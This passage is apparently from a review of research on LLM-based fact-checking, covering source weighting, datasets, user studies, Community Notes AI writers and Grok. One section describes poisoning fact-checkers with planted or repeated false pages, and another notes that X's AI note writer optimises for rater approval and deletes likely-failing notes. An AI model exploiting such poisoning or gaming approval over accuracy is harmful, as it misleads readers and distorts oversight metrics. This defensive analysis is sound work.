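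Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected web pages that argued for each answer. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported.

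They then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, changes that tend to impress people, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Making the paragraph look more relevant raised the win rate considerably, even when the only change was an added opening sentence saying that the text was about the question.

The models date from 2023, and the strongest of them, GPT-4, already showed no link between relevance and win rate. The experiment also left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested whether models respond to a credible style, but not whether they would trust a health agency over a blog. Ignoring style may not be a fault, since anyone can add references to a false article.

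### Experiments with named sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented people, buildings and organisations, so no model could already know the answers. Each model read two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between them. The researchers measured how much source labels changed the probability of each answer. For example, if attributing one answer to a government agency and the other to a social media user raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 65%, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

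Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. But repetition could overturn these preferences. The researchers set a government source against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in preference, in points |
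|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media answer. The models responded mostly to the repeated text. They should have given more weight to a second user, who may be an independent source, than to a second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence. Ten pages with the same error about the NHS waiting list could therefore easily outweigh NHS England's own table.

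In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, using 132 real news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

Suppose a model answers that a country had 20 pupils per teacher, when the true number is 30. The researchers measured how much a site's figure would improve the answer:

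improvement = distance of the model's answer from the truth − distance of the site's figure from the truth

A figure of 30 gives 10 − 0 = 10, and a figure of 60 gives 10 − 30 = −20. A good model should change its answer more in the first case than in the second, and more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. On both tests, the models did little better than chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, although neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at recognising true figures but no better at favouring reliable sites.

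The design makes it hard to say how much harm this does. The researchers varied accuracy and reliability independently, so reliable sites gave false figures as often as unreliable ones did. A model that ignored the site's name therefore lost no accuracy in this test, but it would lose some on the web if reliable sites are right more often there.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect of source names. In one test, for each of 3,855 news events, 12 models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference and sometimes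 strengthened it.

These results are compatible with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, because the publisher is a good thing to consider when choosing an article, but a model that already has a number in memory may give little weight to which source contradicts it. Khan and colleagues also found that models' choices depended on the subject. In a test on research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health and medicine but only 19% on computer vision.

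### When models notice a problem and ignore it

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will rely on. Wan and colleagues found little relation between a model's rating of a paragraph and the paragraph's win rate. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases. The two mostly agreed, but in 38 cases the model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked and the other when choosing an answer.

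A model may also spot bad evidence and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers gave six models a discussion among four sources, one of which supported its claim with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. In their reasoning, models pointed out the fabrication, but they endorsed the source anyway. A source's apparent methods influenced the models to different degrees depending on whether the other sources agreed with it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that search for documents. Prompting these models to be careful made them more aware of contradictions but often made their answers less safe.

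The opposite error also occurs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model had to report what documents claimed. When a claim in an official-style document conflicted with what the model had learned, the model failed to report it as written about a third of the time. When asked to reason step by step, it also misreported many correct claims that merely sounded surprising. A fact-checking system that made this error could misrepresent NHS England's table because the numbers differ from those it has usually read.

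### Fact-checking with conflicting evidence

The experiments so far mostly measure which source a model follows. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, instead measured whether the model reached the right verdict. To build their dataset, CONFACT, they started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google and kept the first ten pages. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of these.

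The researchers took source ratings and descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that reviews news outlets. They tried using them at three steps:

- **Retrieval.** Remove pages from outlets with low credibility.
- **Ranking.** Add 0.8 times the outlet's credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score, then keep the top five paragraphs.
- **Answering.** Keep the usual paragraphs, but give the model a description of each outlet along with them.

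Only 51 of the 287 claims were true, so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 82%. The table therefore shows macro-F1 (in %) for the three small open models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source information | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filter out outlets with low credibility | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Use credibility in the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
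| Describe the outlets to the model | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no source information | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with descriptions | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Source information helped a little at the answering step, made almost no difference when used as a filter, and made the ranking worse, probably because a paragraph from a respected outlet can push out a more relevant one. Removing a doubtful outlet can also hide where a false claim came from, which fact-checkers often need to know.

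Ge and colleagues describe the gains as significant and report a 10-point rise in F1 for Llama, but their results table doesn't show a rise that large. Between methods that differ only in whether the model sees descriptions, the changes range from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 4.5, excluding one baseline figure that looks like a misprint. For direct answers, the descriptions in the table above led to eight more correct verdicts out of 287 for Llama, two for Qwen and seven for Mistral. These gains are encouraging but could partly be chance. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Today's models may use such descriptions better, although the larger GPT-4o showed no clear advantage in the baseline tests.

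Another weakness is the search, which the researchers ran in September 2024, long after fact-checkers had published many of the verdicts. They do not describe removing published fact-checks, so some of the "conflicts" may be leaks that pair a false story with the article that refuted it.

### Media background checks

The descriptions in CONFACT build on the media background checks proposed in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024). A media background check is a short account of an outlet's owners, funding, purpose, known biases and failed fact-checks. Unlike a score, it shows why a source might be unreliable and on which subjects. Schlichtkrull was partly reacting to a chatbot that had denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

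The dataset contains 6,709 Media Bias/Fact Check reports on media outlets. To produce a new report, a language model first generates a draft about the outlet from its training data. The system then runs seven searches on topics such as funding and ownership, extracts answers from the results, and has the model add them to the draft one at a time.

The generated checks left out most of what the volunteers had written. With search, GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts tested, compared with 22.7% from memory. The practical maximum on this automatic measure is below 100%, because a human report compared with itself scored only 84.1%.

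To test whether the checks were useful, Schlichtkrull recruited 11 researchers and chose 20 questions, half on controversial subjects and half on known misinformation, each with two web pages that disagreed. In the first experiment, the participants answered questions themselves. They found it easier to decide which page to trust when they had a background check, rating the difficulty at 1.95 out of 5, compared with 2.88 without one. The questions also seemed somewhat easier to answer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

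In the second experiment, GPT-4 answered each question from one page, once with a background check and once without. Participants compared the two answers:

| Judgement | Better with the check | Better without it | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you prefer? | 165 | 26 | 29 |
| Which gives a better understanding? | 69 | 56 | 95 |

They also rated the answers with checks as much less misleading, at 1.57 out of 5 compared with 2.58. The preference is clear, but the result for understanding is weak. The paper reports it as significant based on a test of whether all three responses were equally common. But the 125 judgements that favoured one answer split 69 to 56, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time.

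None of these measures shows whether the final answers were more often correct. People may prefer an answer because it mentions a source's bias, even if its conclusion is the same. Ge and colleagues did test accuracy, with four researchers and 20 claims. Accuracy was 49.5% without background information, 50.3% with the volunteers' reports and 48.5% when generated checks filled the gaps. The test showed no sign of a useful effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

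Newer models have not solved the problem of missing information. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets and gave several models access to them. The best model, GPT-4o mini, recovered 29.9% of the facts. GPT-5 mini recovered 27.8%, slightly less than GPT-3.5, although it contradicted the human reports less often.

Local newspapers were especially difficult. In a sample of generated checks, 71% of those on local outlets scored 0 or 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One check noted that *The Jackson Sun* had no public record of failing a fact-check, which means very little for a small paper because fact-checkers may never have looked at it.

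### What a site's rating can replace

Ashkinaze and colleagues took their reliability scores from Lin and others, who had combined several organisations' ratings of the same news sites. The combined score is the first principal component, a weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. Ashkinaze and colleagues report that the ratings broadly agreed, which makes them usable as a rough guide. But the raters, like fact-checkers, could also agree because they share assumptions or read one another's work.

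Ordinary readers rate sites quite differently from Media Bias/Fact Check. CONFACT's annotators rated about 96% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better. In one comparison, Media Bias/Fact Check considered 30% of the sources unreliable, and the annotators had trusted 69.8% of the sources it considered unreliable.

Language models come closer to the published ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite studies in which models reproduced human ratings moderately well, and Ge and colleagues' automatic method scored 70% in sorting outlets into high, medium and low credibility. Rating mistakes can affect verdicts, though. Asked whether Britain's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives, the system wrongly rated the site Tax Research UK as highly reliable and then accepted the site's wrong answer.

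Even if a source is rated correctly, its articles still need to be read. A filter that accepts the BBC as reliable would have let through its presenter's error about the growth of the NHS waiting list. General rankings of sources also don't account for expertise. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The models usually rank newspapers above individuals, and that ranking would have favoured *Pravda*.

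### Planted and machine-written sources

Someone who wants to mislead a fact-checking system can publish false pages for it to find. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on such attacks. In one study it describes, accuracy fell as fabricated evidence increased. It fell most for claims without enough genuine evidence, probably because the system had nothing true to weigh against the fabrications. This is worrying for breaking news, when few reliable documents exist. Much of the research used older models such as BERT, so its numbers are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

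Machine-written text makes it easier to produce many versions of a false story. Models may also favour such text when sources conflict, as they did in a 2024 study cited by Schuster and colleagues. Their own results suggest that the false pages needn't look authoritative if there are enough copies.

Schuster and colleagues tested two defences against repetition. An instruction to assess each source and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually failed to restore the original order of preference. They also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original model gave without them. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition on the choice between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2. It also worked for kinds of sources not used in training.

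That is a large improvement, but only for one small model with simple tables. The researchers acknowledge that deleting exact duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. On the web, copies come with new headlines and wording, so a system would have to recognise their shared origin. The researchers did not test the trained model on such copies.

Other defences have weaker support. Filtering by site rating barely changed the results on CONFACT, although its pages were ordinary search results, not a deliberate attack. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models weighed information better when they first had to rate the source's reliability. General warnings failed in other studies, but an instruction to rate the source gives the model a more specific task. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* suggests improving retrieval and controlling which documents a system keeps, so that bad evidence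 doesn't accumulate.

### What constructed conflicts leave out

Many of these experiments use questions that have no correct answer. Schuster and colleagues used tables about invented people, and Wan and colleagues deliberately chose controversial questions. Such tests can show that a source's name changes an answer, but not that the change improves the answer. CONFACT's questions have correct answers, but models may have learned them from published fact-checks during training.

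The models also read very little. Wan and colleagues gave them two paragraphs at a time, Schuster and colleagues two or three tables, and Ge and colleagues usually five paragraphs. An agent may read dozens of pages, follow a link to the original data and search again. None of these tests shows whether an agent would recognise that twenty articles are all based on one press release. Most also give the model no record of a source's past accuracy. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) addresses some of these gaps by varying a source's history, where its evidence came from, and whether sources are independent.

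Finally, many conflicts between real sources disappear on a closer reading. One question in Wan and colleagues' study was whether coral snakes live in Africa. Old World species do and New World species don't, so a page that says yes and a page that says no could both be right. Schuster and colleagues let their models answer "Can't be answered", which most of them rarely did, but that would also be a poor answer to the snake question. Similarly, a model that must choose between 7.6 million and 6.4 million as the size of the NHS waiting list gets no credit for explaining what each number counts.

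## Studies of users and of deployed systems

A system that weighs its sources well and reaches correct verdicts may still be useless to journalists or leave readers no better informed. Researchers have therefore interviewed fact-checkers, run experiments with readers, and evaluated the tools that newsrooms and social media users already rely on.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers' requests have changed little since 2018. In a factsheet that year for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Lucas Graves concluded that full automation was a distant goal and that tools to help people find and investigate claims were more promising. In 2021 Preslav Nakov and colleagues surveyed such tools, including ones that pick out claims worth checking, match them to earlier fact-checks and retrieve evidence.

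For *Show Me the Work*, researchers interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in the summer of 2024. Six of them used AI tools to monitor social media or live debates, and most didn't mind mistakes at this step, because a bad suggestion does little harm and they can compare several tools. They complained more about price and language. A Nigerian journalist could not afford the paid features of debate-monitoring software, and said that most AI tools didn't understand his accent. Some others avoided paid tools because they wanted readers to be able to repeat the check.

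They were much stricter about evidence. They looked for court documents, official statistics or the person who first made the claim, and one avoided citing news articles because they add interpretation. They also compared sources with one another, whereas software usually judges each document separately.

Most participants distrusted software that gives verdicts, partly because they couldn't interpret its confidence scores. One asked how a score of 65 differed from one of 74. Another said that a score of 70% would make him more sceptical unless the system gave a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers.

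Research papers usually score something else at each step:

| Step | What the fact-checkers wanted | What papers usually score |
|---|---|---|
| Find claims | Affordable tools that work in their language | Agreement with labels for which claims to check |
| Gather evidence | Primary sources, with reasons for choosing them | Overlap with the annotators' evidence |
| Reach a verdict | The evidence used, what is missing and why the system is unsure | Accuracy or macro-F1 |
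| Write it up | Every step, so that a reader can repeat the check | Agreement with a professional's text or with the evidence supplied |

A system can therefore improve on a benchmark without becoming more useful. It could get full marks on FEVER with a Wikipedia sentence that none of these fact-checkers would cite. *Show Me the Work* also mentions an earlier trial of a verdict tool, in which journalists reported that it classified only 59% of claims accurately and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant.

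The fact-checkers' priorities for explanations also differ from researchers'. Nine of the ten talked about making a check replicable, but only three raised faithfulness to how the system reached its verdict. Faithfulness may still matter to them, because replicating a check requires knowing which searches and sources the system actually used, and an explanation that lists these has to be faithful about at least those steps.

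The ten participants were volunteers who could do an interview in English, and they described their work from memory. Interviews like these are good for learning why people reject a tool, but they can't show how common an opinion is or whether a tool saves time.

A search for existing fact-checks is easier to measure. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) tested Google's search engine for fact-checks with 1,000 false claims. The search found nothing for 842 of them. The results it did return were usually on the right topic (273 of the 289 in English). A benchmark in which every claim has a known match would credit the tool for these relevant results but would not measure how often it finds nothing.

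Part of the problem was that Google's tool relied on tags called ClaimReview, which publishers could choose to add to their articles, so it missed any fact-check without them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that Google decided in 2025 to end the ClaimReview programme, so a tool that depends on these tags may find even fewer fact-checks.

### Experiments with people who judge claims

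Evidence gathered by software can help people check a claim themselves. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, gave people a short brief before they checked a claim. One kind of brief split the claim into questions and answered them. With these briefs, crowdworkers' accuracy rose by 10% and they took slightly less time. Unpaid volunteers became only slightly more accurate but finished about 20% faster. This approach is close to what the interviewed fact-checkers wanted, since the software supplies material and a person decides.

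On social media, readers are more likely to see a finished verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how such verdicts affect readers, using 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline and the other whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, human fact-checks, ChatGPT's answers, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's answers.

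The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points. The table shows the change compared with people who saw no fact-checks:

| Outcome | Human fact-checks | ChatGPT, always visible | ChatGPT, behind a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment in belief | +18.1 points | −4.5 | −0.3 |
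| Discernment in sharing | +9.0 points | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Only the two effects of human fact-checks were statistically significant. ChatGPT had seemed good at the task, since it called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. But its answers on the true headlines were much worse:

| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | Unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

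The system was right about 21 of the 40 headlines, or 52.5%. If 85% of the headlines had been false, as in many archives of published fact-checks, the same behaviour would have given an accuracy of about 79%. A developer who tested the system on such an archive might have released it with confidence.

The harm came from ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers. Belief in the true headlines it had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The first figure rests on only four headlines and the second on only two, so other headlines might give quite different numbers. The one good effect was that people became 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called true.

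People who pressed the button were also more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. This does not show that ChatGPT's answers misled them, because they chose which headlines to look up and may have chosen ones they already found plausible.

The comparison with human fact-checks can't show why ChatGPT's did worse, because they differed in two ways. ChatGPT's answers were less accurate, and the people who saw them knew that a machine had written them. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) tested the second difference in three experiments with 3,978 participants. Fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true from false whether they were labelled as human or AI-assisted. The quality of ChatGPT's answers is therefore the more likely cause of its failure.

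A newer study, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), found better results for two chatbots that people can tag in posts on the social network X: Grok, which belongs to X's owner, and Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when the researchers named Grok as the author, but not when they named Perplexity. So naming a particular product can affect how people respond, even if a general AI label does not.

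This isn't a strict replication, since both the claims and the models had changed. DeVerna and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. Their finding about that model is out of date, but the reason for it still applies. A system that catches nearly every false claim can leave readers worse off if it also casts doubt on true ones.

Explanations don't reliably prevent such mistakes. *Show Me the Work* describes one experiment in which explanations made ordinary readers rely more on a system when it was wrong. In another, written explanations helped ordinary readers spot false information but did not help journalists.

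### Full Fact's tools in newsrooms

Full Fact's software, by contrast, finds and matches claims but leaves the verdict to people. The charity's staff write every fact-check, and at least two senior colleagues review it, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*.

The number of users seems to have fallen. Full Fact (2024) reported that 45 organisations in 26 countries had used the tools that year, but its *Annual Review 2025* gives 29 organisations in 14 countries. The charity's web page about the tools gives over 40 organisations in 30 countries. Full Fact produced all these counts itself and may not have defined a user the same way each time.

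The best evidence that the tools help comes from a survey of partners in the Arab Fact-Checking Network. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, 12 of the 15 organisations that replied could now check speeches live and publish soon afterwards. Seven of those 12 could not do live checks before. Partners have also published over 200 articles about claims they found with the tools.

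In this survey, Full Fact asked about the right outcome, whether people can do work they could not do before. But it asked organisations it had supplied with its own software, and there was no comparison group. The answers also don't show how many important claims the software missed. Full Fact could learn more by recording how many flagged sentences lead to a published check, and by having someone watch a few speeches without the tool to look for claims it missed.

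The charity also counts corrections. In 2025, leading politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims after its work, 23% more than in 2024. This count is much closer to a measure of public benefit than a benchmark score is, although it does not separate claims found by software from those found in other ways.

Good results haven't made the tools financially secure. Google gave Full Fact over £1m in 2024, directly or through funds it supports, but had ended all of this support by October 2025. Full Fact (2025) called the threat unprecedented. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, reports that the charity's total income in 2024 was £2.9m. The Google money included £443,482 for the AI software.

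### AI-written Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers, starting in the United States, and would use notes written by its users instead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called fact-checkers "too politically biased". Meta still paid Full Fact £342,712 for fact-checking in 2025, but the announcement hurt organisations that depended on the programme. Meta had been the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center's main source of income, according to *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026). In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

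Meta's model was Community Notes, the system on X. Volunteers write short notes with sources under posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count these votes. Its algorithm predicts each rating roughly as follows:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes from only one political side. A note gets a high helpfulness score if people who usually disagree with each other like it, and X shows the note to everyone once the score is high enough.

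Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

Within months, the AI writers were producing about half of all visible notes. They wrote 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to the news site Indicator. Indicator also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that the team's system, the Community Writer, alone produced 52% of helpful notes in June.

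Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones, and their results seem to contradict each other. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

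| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share displayed, all notes on X (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes with a final decision (R Street Institute) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share displayed, posts covered by one AI writer (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, using only people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

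Across X, AI notes were twice as likely to appear as human notes, partly because people write about all kinds of posts, including many that few others see. People can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, which X never displays. Such notes made up 17.6% of human notes. Excluding them would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%, still well below the AI rate.

In Li and Bakker's experiment, human notes often had more time to collect ratings, because X let the AI writer see a post only after enough users had asked for a note. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. X's algorithm pulls the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a note with fewer ratings can score lower even if raters like it equally. For example, suppose that every rating of a note is 0.5 above what the algorithm would otherwise expect, and that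 the pull is as strong as five neutral ratings. The note would score 0.5 × 51 / 56, or 0.46, with 51 ratings and 0.5 × 22 / 27, or 0.41, with 22.

To remove this effect, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the number that would have been displayed did not differ significantly.

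Individual ratings showed a clearer preference for AI notes, depending on the rater's politics. Li and Bakker described each rater's viewpoint with a number v, which is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), their model puts the advantage of AI notes at:

0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

This gives about 0.10 for a rater in the centre (v = 0) or on the left (v = −0.5), but only 0.01 for one on the right (v = 0.5). The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

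Ratings measure approval, which isn't the same as accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, so the two have gone together in the past. But those notes date from before AI writers joined, and X's Community Writer aims for approval at nearly every step:

1. A classifier predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note.
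2. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes. X trained one of them on what people had previously found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. One of them also compares screenshots of the post with the cited sources.
4. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

X also rewards approval by tying an AI writer's daily note limit to its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with 25 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 70 undecided notes has a hit rate of 20% and can write 500 notes a day. With a hit rate of 10%, the limit is 50.

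A system trained in this way may learn to write what raters like, whether or not it is right. Raters might not notice a wrong number in a neutral, well-sourced note. The automatic deletions also make some comparisons less meaningful. A writer that deletes its failing notes early will have a high success rate among notes with a final decision, the measure on which AI did best in R Street's study. A better test of accuracy would have experts check a random sample of notes, including deleted ones, without knowing who wrote them.

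The Community Writer has clear benefits. In June it produced 52% of helpful notes while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings, and the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. The team that built the system reported these results, but X publishes the notes, ratings and code, so others can check the figures.

It is less clear whether AI adds to human work or replaces it. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write another, but people may also have stopped looking for posts to correct. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly steady until March 2026, but that was before AI wrote half of the visible notes, so the count is worth repeating now.

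### Asking chatbots whether a post is true

Users of X can also ask Grok directly instead of relying on the volunteers. They tag it under a post with a question such as "is this true?" and usually get a public answer within about a minute. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

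*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a larger share, with verification making up 17.8% of requests in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. The difference doesn't mean the other count is wrong, because this sample covers all languages and the study used a different definition. Three quarters of users had asked Grok only once, and most answers reached a small audience. An answer from Grok therefore mainly informs the person who asked, unlike a displayed note, which reaches everyone who sees the post.

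In the latest comparison with professionals, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often (57.9% of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The comparison used 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers and comes from a September 2026 version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). In an earlier version with 100 posts, the public Grok bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% among the professionals. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the public bot in that earlier comparison.

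With 188 posts, the margin of error is roughly seven points, so Grok 3 could be somewhat better or worse than these figures. It could also have a similar rate of agreement to the professionals but make different mistakes. Two fact-checkers may disagree about whether a post is false or merely misleading, while Grok could handle these cases well and get some easy ones badly wrong. The researchers could check this by comparing Grok with the professionals only on posts where all three professionals agreed.

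People also ask for checks on a very different mix of posts from the one in most datasets. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. In published fact-checks from 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". The difference is mostly due to what the organisations choose to check. At Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, the share of "true" verdicts was 73.7%.

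The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's verdicts being correct, and 20% of the posts with an answer received a mixed verdict. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample. Its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but the two systems may make the same mistakes. Still, the share of claims rated true is so far from 8% that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. Developers who want to serve these users should test their systems on many more true claims.

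Confirming true claims also helps readers. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks helped almost entirely by making people more likely to believe true headlines. X never displays notes that confirm a post, although volunteers had written 2,981 of them about the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. X displayed a note of any kind on only 3.3% of the posts in the sample, and half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after someone had first asked Grok about the post.

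Grok is fast and will confirm that something is true, but it often doesn't show its evidence. In one set of answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Most of these answers would be of little use to a fact-checker who needs to repeat each step, even if the verdicts were correct.

Breaking news is the hardest test. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's problems during a conflict in which fake and recycled footage spread quickly. Full Fact ran a more systematic trial in 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again after publication.

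In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Many involved images or video. Several models labelled an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real, and Grok misidentified a fire near Glasgow's main station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. The charity doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these results show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

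OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. OpenAI added that links to social media posts are harder to assess than the original images or videos. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested them later. But the fact-checks were online by then, so Google's test could not show how the website would have responded before they were published.

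A strength of the trial is that the models were asked before Full Fact published its verdict, so they could not copy it. Most benchmarks can't rule out such copying. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. It found that models need carefully selected evidence, even if they can reason and search the web. For a new claim, someone first has to produce that evidence.

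Full Fact's second round of questions shows how much the chatbots depend on published fact-checks. All the models that had been wrong about the aeroplane window gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. Some mistakes about other claims remained, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor. AI-written notes also depend on fact-checks, since R Street found that the sources they typically cite include Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check.

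Full Fact is developing a benchmark for chatbots. If it continues to question them before publishing its fact-checks, includes true claims and reports the number of questions, it could measure the chatbots' error rate without distortion from published fact-checks.

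## How to define a task so that its results can be relied on

Full Fact's planned benchmark could show how often chatbots are wrong, but whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on who reads the answers. A fact-checker loses a few minutes to ten wrong suggestions, but readers who are given wrong verdicts may be misinformed. Defining the task includes deciding who will read the answers and what error rate is acceptable for them, before anyone runs a test.

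### Two definitions

Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked authors to say who will use a system, how and to what end. A test also needs rules for evidence, verdicts and errors. Here are two invented definitions with all of these parts:

| | Tool that ranks claims for a newsroom | Tool that answers readers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Fact-checkers who together have ten hours a day to look through posts | A member of the public who pastes in a claim and reads the answer alone |
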